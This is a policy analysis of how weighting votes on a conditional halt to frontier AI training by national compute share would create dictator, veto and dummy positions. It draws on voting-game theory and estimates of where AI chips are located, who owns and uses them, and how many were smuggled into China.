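# Veto, dictator and dummy positions when votes on an AI halt are weighted by frontier compute share

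## What a compute-weighted vote on an AI halt is, and the positions a member can hold

A conditional halt on frontier AI training is an agreement among states to stop training the most capable AI models once AI reaches a level of capability, called the trigger, that the states set in advance. An international organ called the trigger body decides whether AI has reached that level by a vote of its member states. Under a compute-weighted rule, each state's votes equal its share of frontier training compute, which is the computing power that trains, or could train, the most capable models.

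When votes on an AI halt are weighted by compute, a state's power over the result is often out of proportion to its share. A state may be able to decide every question alone (a dictator), block a halt but not start one alone (a veto), or hold votes that can never change a result (a dummy). Its position depends on how many votes each state holds and how many are needed to carry a decision, so anyone can work it out before a treaty exists. This matters because a few countries hold most of the world's AI compute, and the United States holds far more than any other.

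### Why someone has to declare the trigger reached

In late 2026, limits tied to what AI can do are being proposed, though so far more for companies than for states. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

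Any such limit needs a metric. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw two drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Developers could game it, and it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

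Testing models directly for dangerous abilities does not settle the matter either. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, describe such evaluations as an immature science. Changing the wording of a test can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might do harm. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. People can therefore disagree in good faith about a result near the trigger.

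It also leaves room for members to disagree out of self-interest. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied when to relax limits already in force and found that the more accurately a condition tracks the real level of risk, the harder it generally is to verify. Companies with money at stake will also try to meet a condition's wording regardless of its purpose. The same trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification applies to a condition that starts a halt.

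A plain ceiling on training compute would avoid much of this, since inspectors can count operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose a ceiling for that reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. A capability trigger would also require someone to judge whether it had been met.

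### Who decides in the published drafts

Three draft agreements give a fair picture of how their authors have assigned that judgement.

The earliest proposal has two compute limits and no voting rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system that takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) to develop, and regulating those above 10^21. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. They would still have to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would adjust the limits and could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of compute, but does not say who would decide whether a system has reached that level. States would report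 suspected cases to the United Nations Security Council.

Scholefield and colleagues come closer to a conditional halt. Under the treaty they recommend, AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit every model above a compute threshold. If the institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development pauses. The proposal has no rule for what happens when institutes disagree. According to their review, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so institutes would probably have to accept each other's results. In practice, a country's own institute could then decide whether that country's leading model poses unacceptable risk.

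The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most explicit about who holds power. It sets a standing ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, takes all proactive decisions by consensus. Below it, a technical body monitors permitted training and can order a pause if a run shows worrisome capabilities. Each Council member can veto that body's decisions, so either state alone can overturn a pause. Either state can also keep a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP from starting, because such a run needs prior written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

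None of the three weights votes by compute. Neither does Finke, whose options for ending an agreement include approval by a council of experts and a conference where the signatories vote on an extension. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes compute governance between states as still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The closest proposal to a compute-weighted vote is for a jointly owned AGI project whose members would vote by equity. The compute-weighted vote is therefore best treated as a design to test before anyone adopts it.

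### Why votes might follow compute

The practical argument for weighting votes by compute is that compute can be counted. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it consists of physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Population and national income can be counted too, but they have little to do with who can train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which makes their verification scheme workable. A trigger body could use the same chip inventory to allot votes, though it would still have to decide exactly what to count.

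A second argument for weighting votes by compute is that a halt most disrupts the plans of those with the most compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up the American lead in AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. States that bear such losses will want a proportionate say, and may not join without one.

The difficulty of enforcing compliance supports the same conclusion. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that signatories cannot technically switch off each other's data centres, in which case a state's main reason to obey is that a violation would damage its reputation. If the smaller holders of compute outvote the largest under those conditions, the largest may ignore the result or leave. Miotti's draft would let it leave on six months' notice.

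Weighting votes by stake is also familiar. Each member of the International Monetary Fund has a fixed number of basic votes plus extra votes tied to Special Drawing Rights, the Fund's reserve asset (Kurz 2016, *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*).

The case against weighting votes by compute is at least as strong. A halt mainly burdens those with compute, but the harm from a missed trigger would spread more widely. Finke treats the important risks as risks to all of humanity, and on that view a state with no data centres has as much to lose as any other. Weighting by compute also gives the most votes to the states that would lose most from a halt, and so have the strongest reason to find that AI has not reached the trigger.

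Compute is also only part of what makes a model capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A state with excellent algorithms and modest hardware could therefore be closer to the trigger than its share of the votes suggests.

How much these objections matter depends on what each state can do with its votes. The rule may be tolerable if the largest holder can only outvote any single rival, but if it can block any halt, the trigger body can do no more than advise that holder's government. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions.

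### Notation and definitions

A weighted voting game consists of a list of members, the number of votes each holds, and a quota, which is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. In the usual notation, which puts the quota first, [10: 11, 3, 2] is a game in which three members hold 11, 3 and 2 votes and a proposal needs at least 10. Reaching the quota is enough except under a simple majority rule, which requires more than half the votes.

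A member's weight is its percentage of all votes, so a member with 11 of 16 votes has a weight of about 69. Whole votes and percentages describe the same game as long as the quota is in the same unit, but whole votes are easier to add in small examples.

A coalition is any group of members that vote the same way. It is a winning coalition if its combined votes meet the quota. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member's votes. In a vote on the trigger, a winning coalition is a group of states whose "yes" votes are enough to begin the halt.

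Four positions follow from this:

- A veto player is a member without whom no coalition can win.
- A passer is a member that meets the quota alone, whether or not others can also win without it.
- A dictator is both a passer and a veto player, so its vote alone settles every decision.
- A dummy is critical in no winning coalition, so its vote never changes the result.

*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) gives simple arithmetic tests for passers and veto players. In a game with T total votes and a quota of q, a member with w votes is a passer if w ≥ q. The member is a veto player if T − w < q, because everyone else together then falls short of the quota. A member that meets both conditions is a dictator. Identifying a dummy generally takes more work, because one has to check that the member is not critical in any winning coalition.

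These positions depend on the voting rule, not on current politics. Napel (2017), in the survey *Voting Power*, calls this the a priori view, which leaves out alliances, persuasion and the merits of the case. It is useful for comparing rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, but it is a poor guide to how a particular vote will go.

### The positions in games of three

The members are three states, A, B and C. The first three games in the table come from *A Look at Power*, part of an online mathematics course. The fourth has the same votes as the first but a lower quota. The last comes from the lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games*.

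| Game | Winning coalitions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10: 11, 3, 2] | A, AB, AC, ABC | dictator | dummy | dummy |
| [8: 6, 3, 2] | AB, AC, ABC | veto player | none of the four | none of the four |
| [10: 7, 6, 2] | AB, ABC | veto player | veto player | dummy |
| [5: 11, 3, 2] | A, AB, AC, BC, ABC | passer | none of the four | none of the four |
| [51: 49, 49, 2] | AB, AC, BC, ABC | none of the four | none of the four | none of the four |

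In [10: 11, 3, 2], A is a dictator because a halt begins if A votes "yes" and doesn't if A votes "no". B and C together have 5 of the 16 votes, nearly a third, but their votes never affect the result. This is true of the other members whenever there is a dictator, because a coalition wins exactly when it includes the dictator.

Power is less lopsided in [8: 6, 3, 2]. A has 6 votes and needs 8, so it must find a partner. It can still block a halt, because B and C have only 5 votes between them. Either B or C is enough as a partner, so B's extra vote gives it no more power than C.

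In [10: 7, 6, 2], a halt passes only if A and B both vote for it. C can bring A up to 9 votes or B up to 8, but A and B together reach 10 without C. A and B are therefore veto players, and C is a dummy. The Executive Council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same structure. Its two states decide by consensus, which gives the game [2: 1, 1], and the other parties to the treaty are dummies if they are counted as members with no votes.

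A voting rule can have veto players without mentioning weights. The Security Council, where Miotti's draft would send suspected breaches, needs nine "yes" votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members. Napel shows that, leaving abstentions aside, this rule is equivalent to a weighted vote with a quota of 39 in which each permanent member has 7 votes and each of the other ten members has 1. The five permanent members and any four others reach exactly 39. Without one of the permanent members, the other fourteen states together reach only 38.

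This report separates passers from dictators because of the fourth game, though many textbooks do not. *A Look at Power* calls any player whose votes meet the quota a dictator. This definition works there because the course requires a quota above half of all votes. A member that meets such a quota leaves the others with less than half, so it is also a veto player. *A Special Class of TU games* uses the same definition without that requirement and notes that a game can then have more than one dictator. With votes of 11, 3 and 2 and a quota of 3, both A and B would be dictators.

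States might well choose a low quota for a halt because they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed one. In [5: 11, 3, 2], A can start a halt alone but cannot prevent one, since B and C together have the 5 votes needed. That is a weak position for a government that wants to keep training, so "dictator" would be a misleading name for it. The stricter usage, in which a dictator must also be a veto player, has good precedent in *The topology of simple games* (2025). *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (2009) calls a passer a "weak dictator", which keeps the distinction but makes it easy to confuse a passer with a dictator.

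### Weight is not power

In the last game of the table, [51: 49, 49, 2], any two members win and no member wins alone, so C, with 2 per cent of the votes, has the same opportunities as A and B. Napel gives the example of a council with weights of 48, 37 and 15 under simple majority. The first member has more than three times the votes of the third but no advantage in forming a majority, because each member needs one ally and either of the others is enough.

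A member's position depends on the quota as well as the votes. If A, B and C have 10, 5 and 3 votes, a quota of 10 makes A a dictator and the others dummies. With a quota of 12, A keeps its veto but needs either B or C to win, so B and C have equal power. With a quota of 16, no two members have enough votes, so all three have a veto, including C, which was a dummy at 10 with the same 3 votes.

A small member can have far more or far less power than its share of the votes. *A Look at Power* gives the seats in the Scottish Parliament in 2009, which make the game [65: 47, 46, 17, 16, 2] if each party votes as a block. The Greens had 2 of the 128 seats. The Scottish National Party and the Conservatives had 64 between them, one short of the quota, so the Greens could supply the difference. They could do the same for the Scottish National Party with the Liberal Democrats, and for Labour with the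 Conservatives, since each pair had 63. The Greens were therefore critical in three winning coalitions with under 2 per cent of the votes, while C in [10: 7, 6, 2], with more than 13 per cent, is critical in none.

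## Turning compute estimates into votes

Once the members of the trigger body agree on how to measure compute, converting it into votes is simple division. If member i has an amount of compute cᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = 100 × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where the sum covers all n members. Compute in states outside the trigger body does not count.

The hard part is deciding what cᵢ includes. A treaty could credit a chip to the state where it is located, the state whose company owns it, the state whose company uses it, or the state whose developer trained a model on it. These are all the same state for a chip in Virginia that an American company owns and uses, but not for many other chips.

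Members also need a common unit of compute, because AI chips differ greatly in computing power. Most public estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

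Counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's votes. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to 何's (2026) report from Taipei, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

### Where the chips are

The most recent national figures assign compute to the country where it ended up. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

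The estimate relies mainly on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging, a late stage of manufacture, in Taiwan, so analysts can trace them from there to the importing countries. The resulting running total of deliveries includes chips not yet installed in a data centre. It is also weighted towards recent purchases, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. 何 reported that the American share was 78% in the first half of 2026 alone.

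An older estimate counts data centres instead of shipments. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched company announcements, existing lists and other public sources for large AI systems, and recorded the chips, owner and location of each. They found about 500 systems from 2019 onwards that were on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful system of their time. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%, and Epoch AI gave the same shares for May 2025.

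This dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative, but their method finds only systems that someone has made public. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI data on AI supercomputers, advise treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

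Both methods put the United States' share at about three quarters, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. The estimates for China differ more, at 10% and 15%. Some of that gap may reflect the different dates, but how much is unknown.

Counting by location favours states that host other countries' data centres. It is also practical, because inspectors can visit a building and count what is inside. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can even legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Under a location rule, that data centre would add to the American vote.

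### Who owns them

An ownership rule credits each chip to the home country of the company that owns it. The main source is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI starts with the number of chips the leading designers have sold, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and industry analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* lists the designers as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

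At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total by Epoch AI's count. Google had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% combined, less than each of the four largest American owners. The full American share is higher than 71%, because other American companies, such as the cloud provider CoreWeave, also own AI chips. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of chips in a category called "Other", which it does not assign to a country.

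The figure for Chinese companies is half the figure for chips located in China, partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but an ownership rule would credit that to the chip owner's country anyway.

This rule favours the home countries of the big cloud companies over the countries that host their data centres. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) show how much a country's corporate and territorial links to the AI supply chain can differ. They divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country's companies and territory were linked to. Swiss companies were linked to nine elements and Swiss territory to one, while Vietnamese companies were linked to one and Vietnamese territory to four. They add that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough by itself to establish government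 control.

Ownership can also be hard to determine. A technology company may share a data centre with a developer or with outside investors, or pledge it as security for a loan. Epoch AI assigns owners without strict legal or financial criteria. That is good enough for research, but a treaty that allocates votes would need such criteria, and companies' lawyers would test them.

### Adding the smuggled chips

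The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Its analysts estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers by the volume each might handle, added an allowance for buyers who import chips directly, and got about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two. Its range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling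 goes undetected, and the analysts considered detection rates from 10 to 80%.

These figures make it possible to correct the ownership share. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI figures that the newsletter *Weekly* relayed. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide. The smuggled chips are already in that total, since someone bought them legally before they were diverted, so only China's part changes:

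- With the low estimate, China has 1.45 million, or about 7%.
- With the median, it has 1.82 million, or about 9%.
- With the high estimate, it has 2.76 million, or about 14%.

Smuggling could therefore more than double China's votes under an ownership rule, but it would still leave China far behind the United States.

Later evidence points towards the upper part of the range. Nanos and colleagues, who track chip supply chains at the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts of data centres gave OpenAI about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison is loose because the mix of chips may differ and the SemiAnalysis figure runs into 2026.

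The 10% from customs data may already include some smuggled chips, so adding all of this to it could count them twice. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, whereas China records the country where they were made. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Ordinary servers make up part of that gap. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made a similar comparison for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. How much smuggling a customs estimate captures therefore depends on which country's records it uses.

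Counting smuggled chips would also create a diplomatic problem. China would have to declare them to claim votes for them, and the United States would have to accept votes based on breaches of its export law. China might prefer to leave the chips out and accept a smaller weight.

### Who uses them

Many companies that train frontier models rent their chips. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A rule based on use would credit this compute to the home country of the company that rents it.

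Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much the five developers with the most compute had at the end of 2025. All five are American. OpenAI had disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three used 20 to 30% of the compute in operation worldwide. The frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, on the rough assumption that each had half its parent company's chips.

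The five together therefore used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller AI developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and social media posts. No published estimate breaks down this remainder by the users' nationality, so nobody can yet calculate weights on this basis.

Even with better data, the weights would be unstable, because companies can sign and end rental contracts quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies are American, so the deal would not have affected any country's votes. A similar deal across a border would have moved about 1.5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 from one country to another.

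China is the state most likely to gain if compute is counted by who uses it rather than who owns it, because its companies rent computing power abroad, but the size of that gain is unknown.

### Why total AI compute is not frontier training compute

The location and ownership figures cover all AI chips, whatever their use, but a halt on frontier training concerns much less compute. More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the five leading labs, and the labs use a great deal of their own to run experiments and serve finished models to users.

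Total compute is a reasonable stand-in if votes are supposed to reflect a state's ability to train a frontier model, because a company can move many of its chips from serving customers to training. It still overestimates that ability, because a thousand small data centres are less useful for a single training run than one large campus with the same number of chips, and some of the chips in the total are several years old.

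If votes should instead reflect the training that a halt would interrupt, members need to count training runs.

### Whose developers ran the training

For this measure, analysts estimate the number of operations used to train each model, then add up the results by the developer's country. When a company does not publish the number, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and training time, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. As a last resort, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

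Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* is the best available summary for 2026, with data up to August. Poleg adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database by year of publication, dividing a model's compute equally among countries if its developers are in more than one. On this measure, the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute, though the text gives no percentages.

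Shares based on the number of models are different. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same database, lists 50 notable models from American developers in 2025, 30 from Chinese developers and 5 from South Korean developers. The United States had about 53% of the year's 95 notable models and China 32%. But a count gives a small model as much weight as the largest. American models generally take more compute to train, although Stanford HAI cautions that recent comparisons are uncertain because American developers no longer publish their training compute.

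Several of the most resource-intensive recent models come from companies that disclose little about their training, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Poleg's data leave out any model without a numerical estimate, so they probably understate the American share.

Good evidence indicates that states other than the United States and China would have very few votes if votes were weighted by training compute, but no comparable evidence supports any exact split between those two.

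Voting weights based on current training compute also become undefined once a halt begins. Frontier training stops, so every member's amount falls to zero, and calculating a member's share means dividing zero by zero. For any later vote on ending the halt, the treaty would have to use weights fixed from a period before it began, or a different measure.

### An example: a data centre in Abu Dhabi

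Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 14.4 million are in the United States and belong to American companies. An American company also owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with 1 million, and rents all of it to an American AI lab.

The United States has 72% of the world's compute if it is counted by location, and the Emirates have 5% from this data centre. If compute is counted by ownership or use, the United States has 77% and the Emirates get nothing from the data centre. Under a training measure, the data centre adds to nobody's votes if the lab uses it only to answer customers' questions. If the lab trains a model there, that compute counts towards the United States' votes.

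Changing the owner or the tenant changes the result:

| Data centre in Abu Dhabi | Location | Ownership | Use | Training, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American owner, American lab | UAE | US | US | US |
| Emirati owner, American lab | UAE | UAE | US | US |
| American owner, Chinese lab | UAE | US | China | China |

The example resembles a 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi, listed in Epoch AI's data for May 2025, which the Emirati company G42 would build and run with American companies. The campus would include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI would use. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for the full campus is 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, about as much as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The attribution rule could therefore determine whether the Emirates have significant weight in the trigger body or almost none.

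Both states have some control over such a site. The Emirates can send in inspectors or cut off the electricity. The United States can give orders to the American companies and restrict the supply of new chips. The lab decides what to train. A treaty that gave votes to whoever could stop a training run would have to divide that site's votes between the two states.

US export law deals with a similar problem by looking at who uses a data centre's compute, rather than where the data centre is or who owns it. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as a way to stop companies evading export limits through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final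 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

The same rule requires suppliers to get licences to send advanced chips to five further countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. A headquarters test is therefore legally workable. It also favours the United States, whose companies own and use a lot of compute abroad, and host states would have reason to resist it in a treaty.

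Whether members assign chips by location or by ownership, they must apply the same rule to every chip. If the United Arab Emirates could claim a data centre by location while the United States claimed it by ownership, the same chips would count towards both countries' votes.

### Three distributions for testing a voting rule

The reference distribution takes its weights for the United States and China from estimates of where compute is located, because location is the only measure with recent figures for both countries from a single method. Two other distributions show what happens if compute is more concentrated or more widely spread. All weights are percentages.

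| Member | Reference | High-concentration | Diffused |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 (estimate) | 85 (assumed) | 45 (assumed) |
| China | 10 (estimate) | 12 (assumed) | 25 (assumed) |
| Member 3 | 8 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 12 (assumed) |
| Member 4 | 6 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) |
| Member 5 | 4 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 8 (assumed) |

In the reference distribution, the remaining 18% follows from the Epoch AI estimates. Many more than three states actually hold that share, but to keep the arithmetic short, the distribution divides it among three invented states, members 3, 4 and 5, with assumed shares of 8%, 6% and 4%. These are not forecasts for the Emirates, Japan or the United Kingdom.

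The high-concentration distribution represents a count of training runs by the developer's country. It keeps the United States-to-China ratio at about seven to one, as in the reference distribution, and leaves only 3% for everyone else. Poleg's data support that small share. The seven-to-one ratio is a guess for training compute, and the more even count of notable models is a reason for caution.

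The diffused distribution describes a possible future in which the United States still has the largest weight but less than half of the total. No current estimate comes close to it. Its 25% share for China is higher than any of the above estimates of China's compute, even those that use the high figure for smuggling.

### Allowing for error

A voting rule needs exact weights, but estimates of compute share are uncertain by several percentage points. This uncertainty is harmless unless a member's position changes within the range of estimates. If the quota falls inside that range, the member's position depends on whose estimate the members accept.

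A low estimate for the United States starts from 72% and assumes that all the smuggled compute, at the high estimate of 1.6 million H100-equivalents, came from chips that the customs data assign to the United States. This assumption is harsh but not absurd, since Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of chips smuggled to China. The 1.6 million is 8% of the 20 million total, so moving it to China gives the United States 64% and China 18%. The upper figure is 78%, the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026. A reasonable range for a location measure is therefore 64 to 78%.

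The usual tests for passers and veto players still work if they are applied at a member's lowest plausible weight. A member that meets a test at that weight holds the position securely, because a higher weight only makes the test easier to meet. For example, with a quota of 70%, the United States is a dictator at its estimated weight of 72%, but at its low estimate of 64% it needs a partner. Its dictatorship is therefore not secure, though its veto is, because even in the low case the other members' combined 36% cannot reach the quota. Only a quota above 78%, the top of the range, would ensure that the United States could not be a dictator.

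Identifying dummies takes more care, because a dummy's position depends on everyone's weight. The weights must add up to 100, so changing one member's weight changes at least one other's. Epoch AI similarly warns that the errors in its company estimates may be correlated. The sound method is to recalculate the whole game for each plausible distribution, such as 64, 18, 8, 6 and 4 in the low case above. A member can safely be called a dummy only if it is one under all of them.

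## Testing for a dictator or a veto at each quota

Whether a member can decide or block alone depends only on its own weight and the quota, not on how the other members divide the remaining votes. Here s is the member's weight and q is the quota, both as fractions of 1, so a weight of 72% is s = 0.72 and a quota of 60% is q = 0.6.

In these units, the earlier test for a passer, which can pass a proposal alone, is:

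s ≥ q

The test for a veto player, which can block a proposal alone, is 1 − s < q. It rearranges to:

s > 1 − q

The United States has 72% of the votes. At a quota of 60%, it meets both the passing and blocking tests, because 72% is at least 60% and more than 40%. At a quota of 80%, it fails the passing test but still meets the blocking test, because 72% is less than 80% but more than 20%.

A simple majority needs a small adjustment, because exactly half the votes is not enough to pass a proposal. A member can pass a proposal alone if s > 0.5 and block one alone if s ≥ 0.5. The adjustment changes the result only for a member with exactly half the votes. HKUST's *Analysis of powers in voting systems*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example [51: 50, 49, 1]. The largest member has a veto because the other two have only 50 votes between them, but it also needs a partner to reach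 51.

### The four cases and the map

Each test has two possible results, which gives four cases:

| | Can block alone (s > 1 − q) | Cannot block alone (s ≤ 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pass alone (s ≥ q)** | dictator | passer without a veto |
| **Cannot pass alone (s < q)** | veto player that needs partners | neither |

A square map can show these cases, with the quota q along the bottom and the member's share s up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonals s = q and s = 1 − q cut the square into four triangles, which meet where the share and the quota are both one half. Dictators are in the top triangle, veto players that need partners in the right one, passers without a veto in the left one, and members with neither power in the bottom one.

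Changing the quota moves a member horizontally across the map. As the quota rises, a member with more than half the votes moves from the left triangle through the top one to the right one. The United States, at 72%, is a passer without a veto at quotas up to 28%, a dictator above 28% and up to 72%, and a veto player above 72%. It never enters the bottom triangle, so at every quota it can pass a motion alone, veto one, or do both.

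A member with less than half the votes crosses the bottom triangle instead of the top one. China, with 10% of the votes, can pass a proposal alone at quotas up to 10% and block one alone at quotas above 90%. It can do neither at quotas above 10% and up to 90%.

The left and right halves of the map mirror each other. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences in the design of voting structures*, explain this symmetry using the dual of a voting game, in which a coalition wins if it can block in the original game. A member therefore has a veto in the original exactly when it is a passer in the dual. If passing a proposal takes at least 80% of the votes, blocking it takes more than 20%, so the dual rule requires more than 20% to pass.

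If one member is a passer, meaning it can meet the quota alone, no other member can have a veto, because the passer can win without their votes. China therefore cannot have a veto under any quota that the United States meets alone.

### Why a higher quota cannot remove the veto

If one member holds more than half the weight, no quota of half or more can deny it a veto. The proof takes one line. Since s is more than 1/2, the others together hold less than 1/2, and since q is at least 1/2, they cannot reach it:

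1 − s < 1/2 ≤ q

No coalition can win without the large member. This is also true under a simple majority, and it doesn't depend on how many other members there are or how closely they cooperate.

A supermajority requirement can stop a dominant member from acting alone, but it also raises the number of votes that everyone else needs. In the reference distribution, the other four members have 28% between them, which is 32 percentage points short of a 60% quota and 62 points short of a 90% quota.

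Macmillan's textbook chapter *How Weighted Voting Works* gives an example with whole votes that shows the same pattern. Four voters have 8, 4, 2 and 1 votes. The largest, with just over half of the 15 votes, is a dictator only if the quota is 8, but it has a veto at every quota from 8 to 15. The voter with 4 votes gains a veto at a quota of 12, and the voter with 2 gains one at 14.

Raising the quota past the largest member's share therefore turns a dictator into a veto player. How much power the member loses depends on how easily it can find partners. In the reference distribution, a quota of 75% leaves the United States 3 points short, and any other member can supply them, even Member 5 with its 4%. Freixas and Kurz call a member that can win with any single partner, but not alone, a semi-passer. At 80%, the United States needs China or Member 3, or else Members 4 and 5 together. At 90%,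 it can win without any one of the other members, but the only pair it can win without is Members 4 and 5.

These limits only constrain an American government that wants to start a halt, since its "no" vote is still enough to prevent one. The veto is the case to worry about, because the state with the most compute would also lose the most training in a halt.

On some measures of power, a member can stop being a dictator and keep its full score. One such measure, the nucleolus, treats a vote as bargaining over a gain that the members must share. *The power of the largest player* (2018) shows that a member can have all the power on this measure without being a dictator, but only if it is the sole veto player. A member without all the power has at most half. In the reference distribution, the United States would keep its full score until the quota rose above 90% and China gained a veto too.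 The measure captures the bargaining position of a state whose consent everyone else needs, although a vote on a halt is not really a division of gains.

Very high quotas reduce the largest member's advantage. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) calculated power averaged over many possible distributions of weight. The largest member's average power is well above its average weight when the quota is just over half, then falls steadily as the quota rises. As the quota approaches 100%, all members approach equal power because each can block a decision, which means that any member could prevent a halt.

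High quotas also make deadlock more likely. Napel notes that under a supermajority rule both sides of a vote can lose, as when neither the government nor the opposition has two thirds of a parliament. In the reference distribution, both sides lose at any quota above 72% if the United States votes one way and everyone else votes the other. Deadlock favors the side opposing a halt, because training continues until the trigger body decides that AI has reached the trigger.

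### Results for the three distributions

The table applies both tests to every member. Each quota is "at least" the stated figure, except for the simple majority.

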